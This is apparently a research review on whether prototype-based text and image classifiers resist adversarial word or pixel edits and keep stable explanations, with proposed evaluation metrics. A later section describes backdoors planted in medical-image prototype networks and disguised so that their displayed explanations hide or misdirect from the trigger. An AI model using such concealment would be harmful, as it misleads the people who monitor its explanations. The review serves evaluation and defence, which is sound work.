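These figures are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. The task has two classes, so BART and BERT with prototypes did about as well as random guessing. Their ordinary versions did worse than chance because the edits push a classifier towards the wrong answer, and a network that merely became less predictable would also move up towards 50%. BERT's gain of 9.1 points is about a dozen sentences. If the two accuracies were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 6 points, so the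 gain could be due to chance. ELECTRA's result is the strongest, but its prototype version was also far more accurate on unedited SST-2 sentences, at 98.5% against 87.6% for the ordinary version. Part of its 21-point gain may therefore come from higher accuracy in general rather than resistance to the edits.

### Training on edited texts works better

The usual defence is to add edited texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. Sourati and colleagues tried this with ordinary classifiers in the static condition, where they already had edited texts. The augmented classifiers beat the best prototype networks in 71.2% of the comparisons. They won all 15 comparisons on DBPedia, by more than 9 points on average, but lost all five on AG News with ELECTRA.

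Augmentation has an advantage here if the texts added to the training data come from the same attacks as the test texts. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on texts edited by DeepWordBug, then attacked them with DeepWordBug and three other programs. Accuracy rose from 20.1% to 37.4% under DeepWordBug, but by only 3 to 6 points under the other three. A prototype network needs no edited texts, so it might compare better against an attack that the augmented classifier was not trained on. Sourati and colleagues recommend prototypes where efficiency matters more than a few points of robustness, which is a fair reading of their data.

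Comparing prototype networks with only one other defence gives little basis for ranking them among the alternatives. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares its method with eleven others on BERT under TextFooler. The attacks are still current, since *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses TextFooler and PWWS as standard tests.

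### Why prototypes might help

Sourati and colleagues attribute the gains to the prototype network's design. An ordinary classifier separates classes with flat boundaries in a high-dimensional space, called hyperplanes, which they consider prone to noise. A prototype network instead compares a text with prototypes that act as the central points, or centroids, of the classes.

The geometry does not divide the two designs so neatly. Take two classes with one prototype each, at p and q, and let the network assign a text with vector e to the class whose prototype has the smaller squared distance. The text goes to the class of p when

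|e − p|² < |e − q|²

Expanding both sides cancels |e|² and leaves

2e · (q − p) < |q|² − |p|²

This is the equation of a hyperplane, so the network draws the same kind of boundary as an ordinary classifier. The boundary can curve if the network has more prototypes and its similarities fade with distance, but a curved boundary isn't necessarily further from the texts than a flat one.

Experiments that varied the network's settings also fit poorly with the explanation that nearness to a centroid protects a text. If it did, tighter clusters should have improved robustness, but robustness fell when Sourati and colleagues raised the weight of the clustering term, which pulls texts closer to their prototypes. Changing the distance function, the separation term or the closeness term hardly affected robustness.

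They suggest that strong clustering makes the vectors less varied, and cite the mean and standard deviation of the transformed distances between texts and prototypes, which were (−0.24 ± 1.7) × 10⁻⁷ at a clustering weight of 0.9 and (−0.18 ± 1.5) × 10⁻⁶ at a weight of 10. They conclude that stronger clustering gave smaller distances, but the standard deviation at a weight of 10 is nearly nine times that at 0.9. Values this close to zero could also be rounding error from a step that centres the distances, in which case they are not evidence about the clusters.

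Networks with only two prototypes were also easier to fool, while larger numbers of prototypes all worked about equally well. This is surprising on IMDB, where two prototypes could give each class one centroid, the simplest form of the design that is supposed to help. It is less surprising on AG News and DBPedia, because two prototypes cannot represent four or nine classes.

Swapping components between models would test whether classifying by similarity to prototypes causes the robustness. One model would keep the frozen encoder of a trained prototype network but replace the prototypes with an ordinary classifier trained on the encoder's vectors. The other would put prototypes on the frozen encoder of an ordinary classifier and train only the prototypes and the final layer. If only the first model is robust, the extra loss terms have taught the encoder to produce steadier vectors, and classification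 by similarity is not the cause. If only the second is robust, the similarity explanation gains support. Measuring how far each edit moves a vector, and how far the vector was from the decision boundary before the edit, would then show whether prototypes widen the margin or the encoder reduces the movement.

*Prototype Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that passes information through prototypes, and tests it on 3,500 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. It also clamps the prototypes and computes a score that is positive when they account for the model's robustness and negative when other pathways do. The prototypes contributed to robustness overall, but the model is not a classifier and the sentence pairs did not come from a search for its weak points.

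### Robustness that calibration can remove

A targeted attack can also fail because the classifier's probabilities barely change when an edit helps. The attacking program decides which edit to keep by watching the probability of the current label. If the winning class leads by a score of 1.0 and an edit halves the lead, the softmax probability falls from 73% to 62%, a clear sign that the edit helped. Multiplying all scores by 20 leaves every label the same, but the edit now cuts the lead from 20 to 10 and lowers the probability by less than 0.005 percentage points. The program can then barely distinguish useful edits from useless ones.

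Raina and colleagues tested how a model's confidence affects its measured robustness, using a classifier of film-review sentences. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 17.8%. Rescaling its scores to make it extremely confident raised that to 54.4%, though the rescaling did not change the label it gave to any text, edited or unedited. When they ran the attack on a copy of the model with sensible confidence and gave the resulting texts to the overconfident model, accuracy fell back to 17.8%. Extreme underconfidence had a smaller effect, raising accuracy from 17.8% to 21.0% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 32.2% under DeepWordBug. They recommend calibrating every model's confidence before measuring its robustness.

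Sourati and colleagues used five attacks, including the four that Raina and colleagues tested, in the same software library. A prototype layer can easily change a network's confidence, because its scores depend on the scale of the similarities. If similarities lie between 0 and 1 and the weights for each class add up to 1, no class's score can exceed another's by more than 1, which caps the probability at 73% in a two-class task. Raw distances have no such cap and could raise confidence instead. If the final layer received the transformed distances of about 10⁻⁷ and had ordinary weights, the class probabilities would be almost equal. It is unclear whether the published figures are the values the final layer received.

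Static attacks avoid this problem because no program searches the network for weak points. The gains from prototypes were large under targeted attacks and small or absent under static ones, as miscalibration would produce. A more robust network could also produce this pattern, because static texts fool fewer classifiers and leave less room for improvement. Sourati and colleagues did not vary temperature, the number that rescales the scores. Repeating the targeted attacks on calibrated copies of both classifiers would show how much of the gain is real, and would require no new training.

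Raina and colleagues also offer a simple alternative to prototypes. Training at a higher temperature, with calibration applied before the attack, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and under DeepWordBug from 21.1% to 35.2%. Accuracy on unedited text fell by about one percentage point. Prototypes would have to beat this to count as a good defence.

### Large language models and later tests

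Sourati and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 on the static texts, and report that some prototype network beat both in every condition. This holds for the best of three encoders at its best settings. On IMDB, GPT-4o did better than the prototype networks built on BART and BERT under all five attacks.

On the other two large datasets, the comparison mostly measures familiarity with the labels. GPT-4o classified 71.4% of the unedited AG News texts correctly, but between 73.0% and 79.9% of the edited ones under four of the five attacks. The edited texts are a different sample, so the figures need not match, but if the edits were GPT-4o's main problem, it should not have done better on them. GPT-4o received only the category names, whereas the smaller models had trained on many thousands of labelled examples. DBPedia puts court cases under "UnitOfWork", which few people would guess from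 the name. The comparison covers two models from 2024 with one prompt per dataset, so it provides little evidence about how later models would perform.

A literature search found one later robustness test of a text prototype network. In *ProtoTTA*, Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) trained Wei and Zhu's ProtoLens on Yelp reviews and tested it on Amazon reviews with random typing errors, which were not chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses. Accuracy fell from 91.97% on clean reviews to an average of 80.81% over 20 combinations of error type and severity, a loss of about 11 percentage points. It was 89.4% with keyboard slips in 20% of the words and 71.5% with slips in 80%. The test did not include an ordinary classifier for comparison, so it cannot show whether the prototypes helped.

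Abootorabi and colleagues mainly wanted to repair such damage by adjusting the network to the corrupted texts as they arrive, without labels. The adjustment pushes each prototype's similarity towards a clear match or a clear mismatch. On Amazon reviews it raised average accuracy by only half a percentage point, to 81.33%. They also report that the unadjusted network made the same prediction on the clean and corrupted versions of a review only 50.7% of the time. This is impossible if the agreement and accuracy figures refer to the same reviews, because a network that is right on 92% of the clean versions and 81% of the corrupted ones must make the same, correct prediction on both versions of at least 73% of the reviews.

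### A label that survives the attack

These success rates cover only labels, because an attack counts as successful when the label changes. The attacks don't search for edits that keep the label but replace the displayed prototypes. Such edits may be much easier to find, since a shift too small to change the label can still change the nearest prototype. An attack on the explanation would need a different goal, such as minimizing the overlap between the top-k prototypes before and after an edit that keeps the label.

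A low attack success rate can even result from a shortcut, such as reliance on the rating in a film review. TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms, and "9/10" has none, so both would usually fail against a network that relies on it. Success rates alone don't show how much of the prototype networks' advantage on IMDB, if any, comes from cues like this. Rerunning the attacks on reviews with the ratings deleted would show whether the advantage shrinks.

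## Whether the displayed prototypes move with the prediction

Testing whether an adversarial edit changes the displayed prototypes as well as the label requires recording the prototypes shown for both the original and the edited text. Sourati and colleagues did this for three DBPedia articles that they attacked with TextFooler.

### Three edited DBPedia articles

The two prototypes listed for each version are the ones the final layer relied on most, each shown with the class of its nearest training texts. "Agent" is DBPedia's category for people and organisations.

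| Article | Published edit | Top two before | Top two after | Prediction | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diocese of Barra, Brazil | "Diocese" becomes "Bishop" and "Episcopal seat" | P1 (Place), P14 (Place) | P1 (Place), P14 (Place) | stays Place | 100% |
| Inta Ezergailis, an academic | "professor emerita" becomes "poet and scholar" | P2 (Agent), P8 (Agent) | P2 (Agent), P7 (Work) | stays Agent | 50% |
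| Saint Eigrad of Wales | one "saint" becomes "street" | P2 (Agent), P8 (Agent) | P1 (Place), P14 (Place) | Agent becomes Place | 0% |

Sourati and colleagues credit the correct predictions on the Barra and Ezergailis articles to unchanged prototypes, but only the Barra article kept both of its prototypes. In the Ezergailis display, P7 replaced P8, so a reader would see a prototype from the class of creative works used to support classifying a person. The swap may be reasonable, since a poet has more to do with written works than a professor emerita does. In that case, the edit changed something that matters to the choice of prototypes but not to the label.

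The published wording is probably a condensed version of the network's input. TextFooler replaces single words, so it would hardly turn "professor emerita" into "poet and scholar", and Sourati and colleagues did condense the prototype examples they published. The exact word that changed the Ezergailis display is therefore unknown. The paper also doesn't report the prototypes' contributions, so P7 and P8 could have been almost tied before the edit, in which case the swap between them means very little.

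They do publish the texts behind some prototypes of a network with 16 prototypes and a BART encoder, which appears to be the same network because the prototype numbers and classes match. The training texts nearest to P2 describe a Russian footballer and a fictional character from an American soap opera. Those nearest to P1 describe a US Marine Corps air station in Okinawa and a Turkish seaside resort. A reader checking the article on Saint Eigrad would see the footballer and the soap character before the edit, and the air station and the resort after it. The reader would already know about this change from people to places from the label.

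Sourati and colleagues remark that the meaning of their prototypes mostly followed the class label, and their three examples fit this. All three texts that the network labelled Place came with P1 and P14, and two of the three that it labelled Agent came with P2 and P8. Someone who knew only the predicted label could have guessed the prototypes shown for five of the six texts. A Brazilian diocese and a Welsh saint mistaken for a street share only the label Place, yet their top-2 overlap is 100%, the same as between the two versions of the Barra article. The Barra article's perfect score is therefore no evidence that its explanation is stable. With 16 prototypes for nine classes, a class has fewer than two on average, so a list of two can show little besides the class.

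This also weakens the claim that the changed prototypes explain the mistake about Saint Eigrad. The network computes the label from the text's similarities to the prototypes, so the label can't flip unless some contributions change. The move from Agent prototypes to Place prototypes is an earlier step of the same mistake. The word "street" caused it, and a reader can find that word by comparing the two texts but not by looking at the air station and resort prototypes.

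The Ezergailis example shows that an edit can change the displayed prototypes while the label stays the same. Three illustrations chosen by the researchers can't show how often this happens. They are even weaker evidence about the clearest failure, a flipped label with the same prototypes, because only one of the three labels flipped. The prototypes changed in that case, but even if the article had been drawn at random, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 95% among flipped labels. A proper count would have taken little extra work, since Sourati and colleagues had already collected edited versions of 347 articles for one attack on DBPedia alone.

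### A language model that holds steady under rewording

*Prototype Transformer* contains a much larger test on a different kind of model, ProtoT, which predicts the next word of a text. Each layer has 32 prototypes, each acting as a channel through which earlier words influence later ones. The paper claims that the model is stable under edits that preserve meaning and that this stability is "mediated by the prototypes".

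The test has 500 sentence pairs for each of seven kinds of edit. One pair is "He was happy" and "He was glad". The sentences come from Wikipedia, everyday dialogues and news articles, and a filter removes pairs whose embeddings are too dissimilar. For each pair, the test measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-word probabilities for the two sentences. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and lower values mean more stable predictions. The table includes a LLaMA-style transformer and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward. All three models have the same width and depth.

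| Edit | ProtoT | LLaMA-style | Mamba | ProtoT, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.144 | 0.415 |
| Contractions | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| Word endings | 0.050 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| Punctuation and capitals | 0.398 | 0.174 | 0.443 | 0.322 |
| British or American spelling | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Synonyms | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Typing errors | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.076 | 0.186 |

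ProtoT was more stable than the LLaMA-style model on four kinds of edit and less stable on the other three. Mamba, which has no prototypes, was the most stable on every kind of edit except punctuation. A fourth model, DeltaNet, scored 1.066 on abbreviations, which exceeds the maximum divergence between two distributions in either of its usual units. The figures must therefore involve some further step, such as a sum, so they are useful mainly for comparison.

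The last column tests whether the prototypes are responsible for the divergence. The experimenters run the edited sentence again but force each word into the same prototype channels, in the same proportions, as in the original sentence. The score, called prototype-mediated robustness, is the fraction by which this clamping reduces the divergence. If clamping lowers the divergence from 0.10 to 0.08, the score is 0.2.

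The average score lay between −0.093 and 0.013 for all seven kinds of edit, so clamping hardly helped. Abbreviations had the lowest average even though clamping helped about 60% of the pairs, because large negative scores on a minority outweighed the gains. The strongest support for the claim comes from punctuation edits, where clamping lowered the average divergence by 19%, although the average score was zero. The two figures can disagree because the score weights every pair equally, and a pair that barely differed to begin with can get a large negative score from a tiny change. For synonyms, the edit closest to an adversarial word swap, clamping lowered the average divergence by less than 4%.

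Even a high score would not support the claim. A stable explanation requires the edits to leave the prototype channels unchanged, in which case clamping would change nothing and the score would be zero. A high score means that the edit changed the channels and that this change affected the output, so it measures how much of the model's instability passes through the prototypes. A score near zero could mean either that the channels barely moved or that they moved without affecting the output. Measuring how far the channels moved would distinguish these cases, but the test measures only the output.

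The paper's other test is easier to defend. It changes gender, negation or number, which should affect the output, and checks that the output responds. One measure, top-k overlap, appears to compare the most likely next words, not the prototypes. Lower overlap is better here, and ProtoT's was 71% for gender, 77% for negation and 66% for number, against 95%, 88% and 84% for the LLaMA-style model. The paper says that ProtoT was consistently more responsive than the LLaMA-style model, but there is one exception. After a negation, ProtoT kept the same most likely word 81% of the time, compared with 77% for the LLaMA-style model.

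Prototype displays need to be tested with both harmless edits and edits that change what the text says about the property being classified. A display that never changes passes every test with harmless edits but fails when an edit changes the relevant meaning. A network that shows one fixed pair of texts per class passes almost all the harmless-edit tests for the same reason.

A readable label also doesn't establish what a prototype does. One ProtoT prototype responds to sentences about women and girls. In five sentences where "women" was a plausible next word, blocking what the model writes into that prototype's channel made the word less likely in three and more likely in two. The largest drop was from 3.2% to about 2.7%, a relative decrease of 16.6%. Blocking the channel in many more contexts and comparing the effect with the label would show how far a reader can trust it.

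### Exact contributions and what they leave out

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, also build prototypes into a model that predicts the next word, but use them more as a text classifier does. Their model, PRISM, compares the state at the end of the encoder with a bank of prototypes, keeps the most similar ones and adds up what each contributes to the score of every possible next word. In their main experiments, they change the prototypes and observe the output. They do not compare the active prototypes before and after editing the input, so there is no stability result to compare with the one for the DBPedia articles.

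They do provide better tools for one. PRISM's prototypes never reproduce the encoder's state completely, and the model keeps the remainder, called the residual, as a separate term:

score of each word = residual's contribution + sum of the active prototypes' contributions

A reader can see how much of a prediction the prototypes don't account for. In a version trained on simple children's stories, with 1,024 prototypes of which at most 16 are active at once, the loss was 1.25. Removing the prototypes raised it by 8.08 and removing the residual raised it by 0.64, so the model relies mostly on the prototypes, but the residual still matters. In a stress test, an edit could leave the same prototypes active while the residual determines the prediction. A text classifier that shows only its top few prototypes has the same problem, because the display omits the contributions of all the others.

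Ley and colleagues also measured how often two words in unrelated places activate a common prototype by chance. About 73% of random pairs shared at least one. Words whose encoder states were close together shared prototypes 36.5% more often than random pairs. Without the training terms that cluster texts around prototypes, 93% of random pairs shared a prototype, and closeness no longer made any difference. An overlap of 80% could therefore be above chance in one network and below chance in another.

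Their interventions show that prototypes influence the output. After they suppressed 86 of 16,384 prototypes associated with sexual content, a language model acting as judge rated the sexual content of the generated texts at 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, down from 0.668, with no loss of quality. These interventions do not test whether the right prototypes become active when the input changes, but attacks on image models have tested this directly.

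### Changing the explanation and keeping the label

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, looked for altered images that keep their label but get a different explanation. One target was PrototypeDL, a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its design is similar to ProtoTEx's. PrototypeDL encodes the whole input, measures its distance to each of 15 prototypes and feeds the distances to a final layer.

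Their attacker has full access to the model and may change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale that normally runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The changes look like grey noise, but people can still read the digit. In every example below, the network still predicted the correct digit.

| Input digit | Nearest prototype before | Nearest prototype after | Nearest prototype of the correct digit after |
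|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a 2, distance 0.23 | a 0, distance 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 3 | a 3, distance 0.28 | a 2, distance 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 5 | a 5, distance 0.14 | a 0, distance 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 8 | an 8, distance 0.47 | a 0, distance 0.76 | 0.91 |

Going by the displayed prototypes, the network classified the altered 2 as a 2 because it looks like a 0. Across the test set, altered digits were on average about as far from the prototypes of their own class as from those of the nearest other class, whereas nearly all unaltered digits were closer to those of their own class.

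PrototypeDL had passed the stability criterion proposed for such models, which limits how fast the weights of an explanation may change relative to its concepts. PrototypeDL's concepts are the distances to its prototypes. The model's weights never change after training, so it passes trivially. Only the distances change, and they depend on the encoder. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in a second network, which explains digits through learned concepts with variable weights. They altered a 9 so that its concepts resembled those of a 2, while the weights and the label barely changed.

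Part of the confusion comes from ranking prototypes by distance, and ranking them by contribution would remove it. If each prototype supports a single class, the display for the label 2 would then contain only prototypes of 2. The altered image's explanation would appear perfectly stable, with both prototypes of a 2 shown before and after the change and a top-2 overlap of 100%. Their distances, however, rose from 0.23 and 0.34 to 1.29 and 1.12. The similarities, computed as exp(−d²), fell from 0.95 and 0.89 to 0.19 and 0.29, so about three quarters of the displayed evidence is gone. Ranking by contribution would give the reader a sensible list, but it would remove the one sign that something was wrong unless the similarities appear next to the texts.

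### When someone tampers with the model

Zheng and colleagues' attacker alters only the input. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, consider an attacker, such as a dishonest supplier, who has full access to the model and data and can change the model. One of their targets was ProtoViT, an image network that recognises bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. They replaced its prototypes with parts of car photographs.

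The most accurate version of the network identified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before the substitution. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.6% for the largest version and from 84.5% to 77.8% for the smallest. One explanation matched a bird's eye to a car headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. The explanation accurately describes the network's computation, because the headlight is close to the eye in the encoder's space and the network uses it, but it is useless as an account of how to recognise a bird. Baniecki and Biecek add that people tend to look for a resemblance and find one, which would make subtler substitutions hard to notice.

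High accuracy does not show that a network's prototypes make sense. This is especially true of text networks that label prototypes without projection, such as ProtoTEx, because replacing the displayed texts with others would not change accuracy at all.

Baniecki and Biecek also implanted backdoors, which make a model change its answer whenever a small mark, the trigger, appears in the picture. They used PIP-Net models that sort skin lesions into benign and malignant, and bone X-rays into normal and abnormal. The trigger changed the prediction about 85% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by no more than 5 points or so. A crude backdoor gives itself away, because one of the displayed prototypes highlights the mark. They therefore built two versions that don't:

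- In the disguised version, the explanation of a marked picture stays close to the original explanation. By their measure, it deviated only 1.3 times as much as the explanations of unmarked pictures did.
- In the "red herring" version, the explanation changes a great deal (26 times as much) and draws attention to something other than the mark.

The disguised backdoor is the clearest failure of the four described at the start, since it is designed to change the prediction while leaving the explanation practically the same. The red herring is a harder problem for anyone who monitors explanations. The prediction and the display change together, as they should, but the display is still misleading, so a test that only checks whether they change together would miss the problem.

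The backdoor experiments show how far a prototype network's displayed prototypes can diverge from its decision when an attacker plants a cue and tries to hide it. They don't measure how far the two diverge without an attacker. An honest developer faces a milder problem, because ordinary training doesn't push the network to either hide or reveal a shortcut.

### What changes when the input is words

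None of these image attacks carries over to text unchanged. A picture of a digit has 784 pixels, and an attacker can change all of them by small amounts that add up. The attacker can therefore control the encoder's output quite precisely, keeping the predicted label fixed while changing the distances to the prototypes. A 20-word review with ten substitutes per word has only 200 single-word edits, and there may be none that keeps the label and changes the prototypes. Depending on the encoder, text networks could be harder to attack in this way, or a single substitution could move the text's encoding past several prototypes at once.

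A tester can run the network on all 200 versions and record the lowest top-k overlap among those that keep the label. This is the true worst case for one-word edits. Changing two words at once gives 19,000 versions, and testing all of them is still practical for a sample of short texts.

It is also harder to decide what counts as a failure with words than with images. Grey noise on an image of a 2 doesn't turn it into a 0 for any human reader, so an explanation that points to a 0 is wrong. Replacing a word, however, usually changes the content a little. If "professor" becomes "poet", the label "Agent" should stay, but different similar cases may be appropriate. Testing the displayed prototypes therefore requires edits that preserve both the correct label and whatever a person would use to judge which cases are similar, which is much more demanding than preserving the label alone. The simplest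 check is to show people both versions of the text, without any predictions, and ask which training texts resemble each one more. If their choices change with the edit, a change in the displayed prototypes is not a failure.

### Measuring the display against the decision

Top-k overlap is the natural place to start, with prototypes ranked by their contribution to the predicted class. As the DBPedia articles show, it needs a baseline, which is the average overlap between unrelated texts with the same predicted label. If O is the overlap between the two versions of a text and B is the baseline, then

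adjusted overlap = (O − B) / (1 − B)

An overlap of 90% gives 0.86 if the baseline is 30%, but only 0.5 if the baseline is 80%. In DBPedia, two pairs of unrelated texts have matching labels and lists, Barra with the edited Saint Eigrad and Ezergailis with the original Saint Eigrad. Both pairs give a baseline of 100%, which makes the formula divide by zero. That is the right result, because a display that depends only on the label can't show whether anything else has changed.

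Overlap is most useful when the label stays the same. If each prototype supports one class, as in the repaired proto-lm, flipping the label replaces the whole list of prototypes, so the overlap is always zero. Such a network can't fail by keeping the old prototypes with a new label, and the zero overlap doesn't measure how good the new explanation is.

The prototypes' contributions to the class scores carry more information than the list of displayed prototypes. In the earlier example with classes A and B, an edit changed the similarities to P1, P2 and P3 from 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40 to 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and the prediction went from A to B. If the similarities move in a straight line from the old values to the new, they are 0.82, 0.70 and 0.64 four fifths of the way along. At that point A still leads B by 0.82 to 0.80, and the display still contains only P1, because no other prototype supports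 A. A reader who sees only the list gets no warning before the flip, although A's lead has shrunk from 0.36 to less than 0.02.

To capture this, a tester can compute each prototype's contribution to the original class minus its contribution to the rival class, before and after the edit. In the example, A's lead falls by 0.43, from 0.36 to −0.07. P1 accounts for 0.10 of the fall, P2 for 0.15 and P3 for 0.18. If the display shows only one prototype, the reader sees P1 before the edit and P2 after it, which together account for 58% of the fall. P3 accounts for the rest but is never shown. Following PRISM's treatment of the residual, a display could add a line for the combined contribution of all the prototypes it doesn't show.

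Neither overlap nor contributions can detect a shift in the decision basis inside the encoder, as in the earlier change from "Superb acting, 9/10" to "Sterling acting, 9/10". Even if the encoder maps both versions to the same point, removing the praise from each and then the rating can reveal the difference. The numbers here are invented.

| Review | Lead of "positive" | Lead without the praise | Lead without the rating |
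|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb acting, 9/10" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "Sterling acting, 9/10" | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Removing the praise lowers the original review's lead by 0.6 and the edited review's by 0.1. Removing the rating lowers them by 0.2 and 0.9, respectively. The prediction now depends mainly on the rating instead of the praise, although the displayed prototypes are the same. The two drops needn't add up to the full lead, because the encoder may treat the words differently in combination. Deleting words can also produce texts unlike any in the training data, so replacing "9/10" with "2/10" is a useful second check.

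With all of these figures, results that look alike on the screen come apart:

| Label | Displayed prototypes | Contributions | Effect of removing features | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | steady | same | the explanation and the decision both held |
| same | same | much smaller | any | the list is stable and the evidence behind it is not |
| same | same | steady | different | the decision basis moved inside the encoder |
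| same | different | changed | same | the network found other cases for the same reasons |
| flipped | same | changed | any | the change lies in the numbers or in prototypes not shown |
| flipped | different | changed | different | the display moved with the decision; whether it points to the cause needs human readers |

The red herring backdoor falls in the last row, so that row can't count as a pass without testing readers. The method described earlier for planted cues applies here too, which is to ask people which feature decided the prediction and compare their answers with those for a clean network.

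For each pair of texts, the network makes only six passes, covering the two versions as written, the two without the praise and the two without the rating. Most of the effort goes into having people confirm that each edit preserved the meaning.
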